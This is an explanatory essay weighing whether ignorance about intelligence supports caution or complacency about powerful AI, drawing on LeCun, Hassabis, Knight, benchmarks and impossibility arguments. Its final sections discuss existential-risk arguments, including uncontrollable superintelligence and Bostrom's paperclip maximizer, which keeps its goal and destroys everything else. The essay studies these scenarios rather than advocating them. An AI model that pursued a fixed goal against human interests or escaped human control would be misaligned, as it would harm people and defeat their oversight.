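# Does uncertainty about the nature of intelligence favor caution or complacency?

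## What is unknown about intelligence, and what do people conclude from it?

Intelligence is, roughly, the ability to learn, reason and cope with new situations. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied it for more than a century without agreeing on a definition or on a theory of how it arises. Companies are meanwhile building artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do tasks that require intelligence when people do them. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow, which would far exceed people at most of these tasks, although some authors deny that the idea is coherent. Others prefer the term transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI.

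Because there is no theory of intelligence, some people conclude that very powerful AI is unlikely, harmless or too vague to plan for, while others conclude that developers and governments should hold back. An argument that starts from "we do not understand intelligence" is an *argument for complacency* if it concludes that we need not worry or act, and an *argument for caution* if it concludes that we should restrain or guard against powerful AI. These labels refer to an argument's conclusion and are not a judgment of the people who make it.

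### Four kinds of ignorance

A person who says "we do not know what intelligence is" may mean that nobody knows what the word refers to. Or they may know well enough which abilities the word covers, but not what mechanisms produce them, how far they can grow and how much power they bring, or what aims an intelligent system would have. Someone can easily know the answer to one of these questions and not another. For example, a dog's owner knows a lot about what the dog wants but almost nothing about the neurons that make it clever.

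Uncertainty about what the word "intelligence" means is the easiest kind to document. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats intelligence as an "essentially contested concept". The philosopher W. B. Gallie used this term for words that express praise, have many parts, and are used by rival groups who each know that the others use them differently. According to the paper, when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early 2023 model, both sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed on whether it counted.

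At the start of 2026, experts again reached opposite verdicts on the same generation of machines, largely because they used different standards for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, considered current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. At about the same time, four scholars at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment that AGI had already arrived in the form of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to Erika Johnson of the university, they grade the evidence in three tiers: ordinary conversation, expert work such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, and revolutionary discoveries. They think the leading models already meet the first two tiers and that few humans meet the third.

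Researchers seem to share much of what they mean by "intelligence" but lack an agreed way of applying the word. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience, based on criteria that recur across 72 published definitions. Among the 303 who finished, 86% included generalization (handling new kinds of data and situations) in what they mean by intelligence, 83% chose adaptability and 83% chose reasoning. Yet 62% thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately. About 71% denied that the language models of the day were intelligent, but the survey closed in January 2025, when models were much weaker than those of late 2026. The sample also leans toward Western academics with an interest in the subject, and another 86 people started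 the questionnaire without finishing it, many of them stopping just as the questions turned to intelligence.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

A public quarrel in December 2025 shows how far experts can disagree about the word "intelligence". Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science) who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he reasoned that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is specialized. In his view, humans feel general because they cannot see what they are unable to do. His favorite example is chess, where a good player has to explore a large tree of possible moves and the human brain has too little memory to do this.

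Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals across all environments that a computer could simulate. Nobody claims that humans have this ability. Hassabis made the more modest claim that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. In this respect he likened brains to Turing machines, the idealized computers with unlimited memory that mathematicians use to define what is computable.

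Hassabis and LeCun both accept the "no free lunch" theorems, mathematical results showing that no learning method beats all others on every possible problem. Hassabis grants that any finite system must specialize to some degree. Their remaining disagreement is largely about which standard of generality to use. A person with unlimited time and paper could work through every line of a chess game and play perfectly, so by Hassabis's standard the person is general. LeCun's point is that the same person, with ordinary memory and limited time, loses to a cheap chess computer.

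LeCun's denial is also narrower than it sounds. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he rejected the word "general" but said he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. His more substantial disagreement with DeepMind is about the route and the timing. He calls predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional and thinks that language models alone will not produce it, whereas Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that a "minimal AGI" could arrive as early as 2028. Settling the meaning of "general" would not resolve this dispute, which is about mechanisms.

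LeCun then joined a proposal to drop the term AGI. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort existing definitions of AGI by how wide a range of tasks they cover and by whether the system must already be able to do those tasks or only be able to learn them. They then require that a definition be consistent, describe something feasible, and give people a way to measure progress. A system that does everything fails on feasibility, because finite resources spread over infinitely many tasks leave nothing for each. A system that does what humans do is feasible, but in their view it is not general, so calling it general is inconsistent. They fault OpenAI's definition, a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, on two counts, because economic work is only a part of all tasks and the list of jobs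 to check keeps growing.

Their replacement is superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI), meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human range. They measure it by how fast the system learns new tasks. They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its finite memory, time and attention limit it to a tiny part of all possible problems.

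Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks from SAI by requiring "utility", which they leave undefined, though they mention economic value and social agreement as candidates. A system that learns chemistry in an hour and plumbing in a year has no single learning speed until someone decides how much each subject counts. Part of the disagreement about what "general" means has therefore become a disagreement about what "utility" means. SAI is also a more demanding target than most definitions of AGI, since the system must be able to surpass humans at every human task. Giving up the word "AGI" for their reasons doesn't lower any estimate of what machines will be able to do.

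### Mechanisms, growth and aims

Researchers do not fully understand the mechanisms that produce intelligence in brains or in machines. In a conversation with Manyika, LeCun listed the emergence of intelligence from interacting neurons among the open questions of science, alongside the emergence of life from interacting proteins. Engineers know how they trained a language model, but they are far from knowing why the training produced the abilities it did. In Johnson's account, Leon Bergen, one of the San Diego scholars, said that "we do not understand why we were successful." He added that this gap matters more as the systems grow more capable, which is a mild argument for caution.

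Computer science sets some limits on how far intelligence can grow. In the traveling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest route through a set of cities, the number of possible routes grows extremely fast as cities are added. LeCun points out that most interesting problems are intractable in a similar way, so no mind can solve everything. But these results do not show how far ability can rise above the human level, which probably varies by field. In chess it can rise a long way. Goldfeder and colleagues remark that it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program far stronger than Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best human player ever.

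Greater ability need not bring greater power, either. LeCun expects that people will direct AI systems smarter than themselves much as a professor directs a brilliant doctoral student, and "will still be their boss". His prediction is as much about institutions and control as about intelligence, and a precise definition of intelligence would not show whether it is right.

LeCun argues, in reply to people who fear superintelligence, that being intelligent is different from wanting to dominate. If he is right, we can't infer from a system's intelligence that it will seek power or that it will be kind. Its aims would have to come from something else, such as its training or instructions, and we would have to look there for evidence about them.

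### The two arguments in bare form

Both arguments start from the same premise, and in everyday debate people often jump from it straight to the conclusion. Written out with the steps in between, the argument for complacency runs:

1. Nobody has an agreed definition or theory of intelligence.
2. If nobody has an agreed definition or theory of a thing, a powerful version of it is unlikely to appear soon, or unlikely to do much harm.
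3. If a danger is unlikely or slight, nobody need act against it.
4. Therefore nobody need act against powerful AI.

And the argument for caution:

1. Nobody has an agreed definition or theory of intelligence.
2. If people build a powerful thing of which nobody has an agreed definition or theory, there is a serious chance that it will do grave harm.
3. If there is a serious chance of grave harm, people should restrain the thing or guard against it.
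4. Therefore people should restrain or guard against powerful AI.

The second premise in each list is the missing one. It connects ignorance to a belief about the world, and without it the shared starting point supports neither side. The third premise, which connects that belief to a policy, also tends to go unstated, perhaps because it seems too obvious.

The second premise depends on the kind of ignorance. If the ignorance is about mechanisms, an argument for complacency needs a premise like "people cannot build what they do not understand", while an argument for caution needs one like "people cannot reliably control what they do not understand". If it is about aims, the argument for complacency needs the premise that unknown aims are probably harmless, and the argument for caution needs the premise that they may well conflict with human ones. A speaker can also switch between kinds of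 ignorance without noticing, for example by starting from the many meanings of "AGI" and ending with a forecast that nobody will build it. LeCun is a counterexample to that inference, since he rejects the term but still expects such machines to be built.

Some arguments for inaction rely on ignorance alone and make no claim about how likely the danger is. One example is the argument that nobody can plan against a danger that nobody can define. Other people hold that ignorance about a possible catastrophe is enough to justify restraint, whatever the probability.

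The conclusions that people draw are likewise of different sorts:

| Conclusion for complacency | Its opposite | Belief or policy? |
|---|---|---|
| People will not build very powerful AI soon | They may build it soon | Belief |
| It would not be dangerous | It could do grave harm | Belief |
| Nobody can usefully plan for it | Some preparations would help | Belief (about what planning can achieve) |
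| Nobody need do anything | Developers and governments should restrain it or guard against it | Policy |

People combine these rows in many ways. LeCun expects human-level machines but does not expect them to dominate anyone. One of his critics could agree that powerful AI is far off and still want governments to prepare now, because preparation is slow. A person could also consistently believe the danger is real and oppose restraint, because they think restraint would do more harm than it prevents.

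The first two opposing claims in the middle column are hedged with "may" and "could", so some disagreements are smaller than they look. A person who sees a 10% chance of very powerful AI within ten years can sincerely say both that it probably will not come soon and that it may.

### Probability, value and kinds of uncertainty

Numbers help to separate these statements. A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Someone looking for lost keys might give 0.7 to the coat, 0.2 to the car and 0.1 to everywhere else. Because the keys must be in exactly one of these places, the credences should add up to 1.

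*Expected value* is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a $600 bicycle has a 5% chance of being stolen by the end of the year. The expected loss is 0.05 × $600 = $30. A $20 lock that cuts the chance to 1% reduces the expected loss to $6, for a total expected cost of $26. The lock is therefore worth buying, even though the owner believes the bicycle would most likely be safe without it. A belief that sounds complacent can thus go with a cautious policy. If the lock cost $30, an owner with the same belief would do better not to buy it.

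The bicycle owner can look up theft statistics, but the economist Frank Knight thought that many important decisions have no such statistics to draw on. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar instances is known, and "uncertainty" for cases in which it is not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. The book gives champagne making as an example of risk. A nearly constant share of the bottles burst, so the producer treats the breakage as an ordinary cost. A couple opening the first bakery in a remote village face uncertainty, because they have an opinion about whether it will make money but no similar villages to check it against.

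Statisticians estimate a probability from a set of past cases, called a *reference class*, and people disagree about which class, if any, is right for powerful AI. Knight did not think that this kind of disagreement excuses anyone from judging. He wrote that in a single isolated decision, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty can be measured, because they still turn an opinion into something like odds and act on it. He added that most decisions are not really isolated, since gains and losses can even out over a lifetime, except those that stake a whole fortune or a life. On the gloomier views of AI, decisions about it fall under that exception.

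Knight also described an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportion. A man who has to bet on the color of the next ball must act as though the chances were equal, even if another man knows that three-quarters of the balls are red. His bet follows the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing favors one over another. The economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Scott Alexander have argued in part about whether any such rule works for something as open-ended as the future of AI.

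*Model uncertainty* is doubt about whether the theory or model behind an estimate is right, separate from doubt about the numbers put into it. For example, a car's navigation system may estimate arrival at 10:42 and usually be right to within five minutes. If a bridge on the route collapsed last night and the map still includes it, the error could be much larger. A driver who has heard rumors about the bridge should be less sure of the arrival time than the system's usual accuracy would justify.

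*Deep uncertainty* goes further. Kwakkel explains in *Managing deep uncertainty* that the people involved in a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how the system behaves, how likely the various futures are, and how much each outcome should count. For example, parents deciding whether to move their family across the country for a job may disagree about how children adapt to a new school, whether the employer will survive, and whether money matters more than living near the grandparents. More careful calculation will not settle the decision, because they have not agreed on the inputs.

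People who argue about powerful AI often disagree about what produces intelligence, how likely a catastrophe is, and how to weigh cured diseases against a small chance of losing everything. Two of them can therefore each calculate an expected value correctly and still favor opposite policies.

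## Can people build an intelligence they do not understand?

Engineers do not build a suspension bridge without knowing how cables carry a load, and intelligence looks much harder to make than a bridge. That comparison supports a popular argument for complacency:

1. People cannot build a thing unless they have a theory of how it works.
2. Nobody has a theory of how intelligence works, and nobody will have one soon.
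3. Therefore nobody will build an intelligent machine soon.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and few researchers would dispute that we lack a theory of intelligence. The other premise, that people need such a theory to build an intelligence, is doubtful.

### Things that came before their theory

*What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Animals varied, those that coped better left more offspring, and after hundreds of millions of years some of their descendants were human. So a process can produce intelligence without a theory of it. But natural selection had far more time than any company has, and the example doesn't show whether people can do the same thing quickly.

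Steam engines are a closer match, because people built them. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and in the 1760s James Watt greatly reduced the fuel such engines needed. Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine only in 1824, and physicists formulated the first two laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Newcomen did know that cooling steam leaves a partial vacuum and that the air outside then pushes the piston in. He and Watt lacked a general account of heat and work, but they managed without one because they could compare engines by how much water each pumped for a given amount of coal. Even today nobody can mathematically analyze everything that happens inside a steam engine. Rapaport (2023) remarks in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that this does not stop anyone from building one.

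These examples are consistent with a weaker premise, that builders need some control over the process and some way to tell a better result from a worse one. AI developers have both.

### How gradient descent trains a network

Early AI researchers mostly tried to write down the rules of thought themselves. Developers of today's systems instead use a *neural network*, a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights, and let a procedure called *gradient descent* find the weights:

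1. Start with random weights, feed in an example and let the network compute an answer.
2. Compare the answer with the correct one and express the error as a single number, the *loss*.
3. For each weight, calculate the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly.
4. Move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat with new examples.

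Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by w. A 2-mile ride cost $6 and w starts at 1, so the prediction is $2. The loss, here the squared error, is (2 − 6)² = 16. Its slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w will lower the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The prediction rises to $3.60 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step brings w to 2.28, and further steps bring it closer to 3, the fare in dollars per mile, although nobody programmed that number into the network.

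Developers first train a language model, which has billions of weights, to predict the next word of a text. If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.02, the usual loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If an adjustment to the weights raises the probability to 0.04, the loss drops to about 3.2. After this training, developers let the model attempt tasks such as programming problems, score the attempts, and adjust the weights to make successful behavior more likely.

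Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, write the quantity that training minimizes as (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). In words: run the network f on each of n examples xᵢ, measure the loss ℓ against the right answer yᵢ, and take the average. The formula contains nothing about grammar, arithmetic or planning. A network acquires such abilities because they lower the loss, and its developers often learn that it has them by testing it. (Whether that is dangerous is a separate question.)

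### What the method had produced by late 2026

In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues tested AI agents on 240 projects in fields including architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Freelancers had already done most of these projects for pay. The professionals took 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Human judges compared each AI result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, compared with 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

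The testers keep 230 of the projects private, so models have little chance to memorize the answers. But the index leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with other people, and Fable 5.2 still fell short on more than half of the projects it includes.

Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. On a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every such rule maps at least one line into itself. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum mechanics, maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) recounts the problem's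 long history. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that some bounded operators on Banach spaces, a broader family, have no such subspace. In 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has one, but withdrew it after a gap was found.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that proves the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Claude built on a related result OpenAI had published in October to construct an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Go Check Yourself reports in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) that the proof passed three separate proof-checking programs and that the formal statement does concern Hilbert spaces.

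Nobody wrote the rules Claude uses to look for a counterexample. A defender of the original argument can still say that neither freelance work nor mathematics amounts to real intelligence. But then a freelancer or a government can no longer learn much about what machines will be able to do from the conclusion that nobody will build an intelligent one soon.

### Is an essential piece missing?

LeCun accepts that training produces useful abilities nobody designed, but he thinks that human-level intelligence requires a *world model* and that language models lack an adequate one. A world model is an internal picture of how the world works that lets a system predict the consequences of its actions. He describes planning as predicting what each possible action would lead to and choosing accordingly. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really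 is* that LeCun thinks language models succeed because language is easy compared with the physical world.

LeCun's main evidence is the uneven record of today's machines. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) quotes him asking why systems can win mathematical olympiads while nobody has a domestic robot. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, he said, yet millions of hours of recorded driving have not taught a machine to drive by imitation alone. LeCun has a stake in this debate because his company has raised over $1 billion to build world models (Brown University, 2026). The firms that predict the opposite also have a stake, in language models.

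The gap in robotics may have a less fundamental cause. According to *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026), AI agents have repeatedly surpassed people where they can learn from many quick, harmless attempts, as in games. In robotics each attempt takes time and may break something, so the same method becomes impractical. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of simulated robotics, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor. This fits the explanation, since a simulated robot can fail without breaking anything real. The paper proposes letting agents practice inside a world model, which is a learned simulator of the world. LeCun could therefore be right that AI lacks world models but too pessimistic about how hard they are to add.

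Human-level AI could be near even if language models are a dead end. LeCun himself is building an alternative. He also considers safety work premature, but that is a claim about when to act. Hassabis agrees that current designs are not enough, and lists learning from few examples, continual learning and long-term memory among the gaps. Yet Kahn reports that Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%. Anyone who argues that nobody will succeed soon because this design will fail is also assuming that no other design is within reach.

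Erik Larson argues in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that AI lacks *abduction*, the inference from an observation to a plausible explanation. For example, a person who comes home to a wet kitchen floor may suspect the dishwasher without considering every possible source of water. According to The Next Web (2021), many people call this ability common sense. As a review from the Independent Institute summarizes the book's argument, human-level intelligence requires abduction and nobody knows how to program it, so computers do not have human-level intelligence.

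That conclusion applies only to present computers. Extending it to future ones requires assuming that a machine can only do what somebody knows how to program, which gradient descent disproves. Larson would need to show that training on statistical patterns cannot produce good guesses. Claude's counterexample is evidence that it can, since finding it required picking a promising construction from endless possibilities, though this does not prove that machines have common sense about kitchens.

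### Arguments that it is impossible

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they reasoned that AGI would have to converse as humans do, that a computer program can only carry out a mathematical model, and that no mathematical model can capture human dialogue. Their 2026 paper generalizes the argument using the concept of ergodicity.

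A process is *ergodic*, roughly, if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that isn't. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a single player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic in much messier ways, so that the future never follows the same statistical distribution as the past. A network that minimizes its average loss on past examples is therefore not guaranteed to do well on new ones.

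They are right about the guarantee. But a student who has passed every practice exam has no guarantee of passing the real one either, and this doesn't show that the student will fail. Simon (2023), reviewing their book, points out that people also cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes using flawed approximations. If that counts as coping, a machine can do it too, and if it doesn't, humans can't cope either, so AGI doesn't require it.

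Landgrebe and Smith also argue that engineers could never copy the brain, because they would need the right equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. Simon answers that predicting where one hurricane will make landfall is different from building a model that behaves like hurricanes in general. AGI requires only the second. Rapaport draws the same distinction and adds another, between "nobody currently knows how to model this" and "nobody could ever model this". Mathematicians have proved the stronger kind of claim for the halting problem, showing that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith make the stronger claim about intelligence but support only the weaker one.

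Their argument also relies on a mathematical version of the premise that building something requires a theory of it. They say that without an adequate model of a system, no amount of computation will reproduce its behavior. Yet they are materialists, and they say the human brain responds well to situations it was not prepared for. Natural selection made that brain without any equations for it. They therefore need to explain why a training process could not do something similar.

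Landgrebe and Smith predict that, on tests whose material is constantly renewed, machines will fail at sequences of words absent from their training data. They distrust most existing tests, with some reason. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently in a popular programming benchmark, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. But Claude's training data cannot have contained the invariant subspace proof, because the proof did not exist until Claude found it. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and so is not a complex system in their sense. The private freelance projects are a better test of their prediction, and performance on those has risen steeply. An even better test would be to have a machine run a small business for several years, as new competitors appear and laws change.

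All of these critics say what intelligence requires, whether it is a world model, abduction or the ability to handle non-ergodic surroundings. Each claim is a partial theory of intelligence, which any argument for impossibility needs. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion machines because they have the laws of thermodynamics. Before those laws were known, a skeptic could only point to a long series of failed attempts. Likewise, a person who says that nobody knows what intelligence is cannot also say that machines can never have it, because that would mean knowing something intelligence requires and machines must lack. The critics may turn out to be right, but their arguments are only as strong as their theories of intelligence.

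### When does failure so far predict failure later?

Someone with no theory can still argue from experience that machines will go on failing at this because they have failed under every condition anyone has tried. Anders Sandberg examines a historical case of this reasoning in *Don't Worry – It Can't Happen*, a post named after a 1940 *Scientific American* article. People had begun to fear that experiments with uranium might set off an explosive chain reaction. The article described a French experiment as reassurance. In it, splitting atoms released neutrons that split further atoms, but the neutrons were too fast to split many, and the reaction died out. The French physicists warned that this might hold only for their setup, but according to the article, most scientists thought it very likely held in general.

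Within about five years, people had built a reactor and a bomb. Engineers slowed the neutrons with a material called a moderator, or used plutonium, in which fast neutrons also cause fission. Sandberg concludes that such a reassurance works only if the conditions cannot be changed, if the result extrapolates smoothly to new conditions, or if the impossibility is relevant to the risk. He lists these as alternatives, but relevance makes more sense as an extra requirement. For example, language models may always make some things up, but Sandberg notes that people who do the same can still be dangerous.

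LeCun's objection to language models does not meet Sandberg's first condition, because developers can change the design and LeCun is trying to. Landgrebe and Smith do claim that the conditions cannot change, so their argument depends heavily on their mathematics. As for smooth extrapolation, an observer who saw agents fail at 97.5% of freelance projects in October 2025 would have been badly wrong to expect about the same a year later. Von Hippel (2026), in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, describes a similar case in physics. Well-informed people had assured him that language models were near a ceiling and would do no impressive work in the field. He publicly challenged AI companies to do a very hard calculation, and Claude completed it about a month later.

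However, the 1940 article is memorable because it was wrong. People rarely share old articles that correctly told readers not to expect a perpetual motion machine. The case shows that this kind of reassurance can fail, but not that it usually does.

### Success without theory has limits too

The same caution applies to people who expect progress to continue because it has continued so far. Tech Monitor recounts the story of Bertrand Russell's turkey, which was fed every morning at nine and concluded that it always would be, but was killed on Christmas Eve. Engine builders improved their machines for a century before Carnot, but they could not have learned from that record where the improvement would end. Carnot's work implies that an engine running between a boiler at 450 kelvin (177 °C) and surroundings at 300 kelvin (27 °C) can turn at most 1 − 300/450, or a third, of its heat into work.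 Builders can raise that limit only by changing the temperatures.

Nobody has a formula like Carnot's for intelligence, so nobody knows whether a ceiling lies just above today's systems or far beyond them. The Remote Labor Index cannot show where it is. Two more rises as large as the last one would take the score to about 119%, above the maximum of 100%, and even a perfect score would only mean matching professionals on self-contained projects. If further progress depends on new ideas, as Hassabis thinks, its timing is even harder to predict because, as Von Hippel observes, nobody knows how hard an idea is to find until somebody finds it.

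Human brains prove that a physical system can reach human-level intelligence. There is no known example of a general intelligence far above that level, so a forecast of superintelligence needs evidence beyond the recent pace of progress, such as the supply of chips and data or the cost of letting a machine practice.

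## If nobody can define intelligence, does the case for danger fail?

People who worry about superintelligence fear machines much smarter than people. Some critics reply that "smarter than people" has no clear meaning, so there is nothing definite to worry about. Their argument for complacency does not depend on any limit to what engineers can build. They also go further than LeCun's complaint about the word "general" by questioning whether anyone can rank minds at all.

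### Intelligence without a ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks readers to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is worse than people at most other things. Kelly concludes that intelligence is a bundle of many abilities and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

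The lack of an agreed definition of intelligence doesn't by itself defeat the case for danger. Suppose three systems take tests in chess and cooking, each marked out of 10. System A gets 9 for chess and 3 for cooking, B gets 5 and 7, and C gets 10 and 8. To rank A against B, someone has to decide how much each subject counts. If chess makes up 70% of the total, A wins by 7.2 to 5.6, and if it makes up 30%, B wins by 6.4 to 4.8. But C beats both whatever the weights, because it scores higher in each subject. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so he is describing something like C. His definition doesn't require a single scale, though it is vague about which domains count.

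Kelly also doubts that anything like C will exist, because engineers always face trade-offs. He notes that after 200 years of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This is a reasonable argument that C is unlikely, though trade-offs are less strict for a developer who can add more chips or let a system call on specialized programs. A machine can also be dangerous without beating people at every task, as a bulldozer is.

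The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, accept Kelly's premise. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they argue that any way of weighing all the possible goals and environments is arbitrary. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle. People also make ridiculous mistakes, as with optical illusions, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. So neither one bizarre failure nor a high IQ score can show whether a system has broad ability.

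Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a lopsided AI is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything. But they also relay the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that people who expect a humanlike machine to appear before any superhuman one may be caught off guard. Her warning turns Kelly's premise into an argument for caution.

Whether uneven abilities make an AI safer depends on how many of those abilities it needs to do harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 30% chance of reaching a dangerous level in each of four abilities, independently of the others. If a catastrophe requires all four, the chance that the system could cause one is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If any one is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

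Abilities can also improve together. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one Capabilities Index. It reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score has risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as before. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 75. Economists can similarly argue about how much bread and rent should count in a consumer price index, but when nearly all prices rise, every sensible version of the index rises too.

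### What computational hardness rules out

*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay from the investment firm Pebblebed, makes a stricter objection. It argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate its limits, because no mathematical concept corresponds to the word. The essay therefore calls the probability of an AI catastrophe a "type error", a programmer's term for mistakes like adding a number to a word.

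The essay recommends reasoning about hardness instead. In computer science, a problem is hard if there are strong theoretical reasons to doubt that anyone can solve it efficiently, as with the traveling salesman problem. Cryptographers protect messages by making an eavesdropper solve a hard problem, and Pebblebed suggests that people could contain AI in a similar way.

Computational hardness limits every possible mind, but people do great harm within the same limits. A salesman can save a lot of fuel with a good route that isn't the shortest, and a thief who can't break a cipher can trick somebody into revealing the password.

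The charge of a type error fails for any outcome that people could recognize if it happened. "More than a billion people die because of an AI system" is a meaningful sentence even if nobody can define intelligence, and a person can assign it a probability, well founded or not. Pebblebed has a stronger point when it asks people who want drastic restrictions to make claims that evidence could refute, which requires them to say which abilities they fear.

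### Does the argument use one word in two senses?

Another objection is that the case for danger changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument as follows:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
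3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival.

Bostrom named the second premise the *orthogonality thesis*. His standard example is an AI that sets out to make paperclips, does so with enormous skill, and destroys everything else in the process.

Müller and Cannon think each premise is true of only one kind of intelligence. The first is true of *general intelligence*, the whole range of human abilities and more. The second is true of *instrumental intelligence*, skill at reaching whatever goal one has been given. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and they sometimes change them for ethical reasons. A machine that exceeds people in general intelligence should be able to do this too, so it might give up the goal of making paperclips. A machine with only instrumental intelligence could be like a program that plays the board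 game Go superbly but has no information about anything outside the game.

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that the paperclip machine could reflect on its goal, but argues that it would need a standard to compare making paperclips with, for example, protecting ecosystems, and the only standard it has is the number of paperclips. Keeping its current goal nearly always scores higher by that standard. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as when a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changes its goal. He also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that could motivate any mind that understood them.

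Häggström's reply answers the charge of ambiguity. The Go program is harmless because its skill is narrow, and a system could be skilled at a very wide range of tasks without revising its goals on ethical grounds. But he describes a machine that judges everything by one fixed goal, and real systems may not work like that. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that a system could behave like someone who tries to make Walmart profitable but doesn't look for every possible way to increase profits, such as manipulating everybody's brains.

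Intelligence and values may also be linked by the way they arise. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that the paperclip scenario is unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If AI training links learning and values in a similar way, some combinations of ability and goal will be rare. However, the values that training favors need not be good for people, just as the values that evolution favored in tigers are not good for deer.

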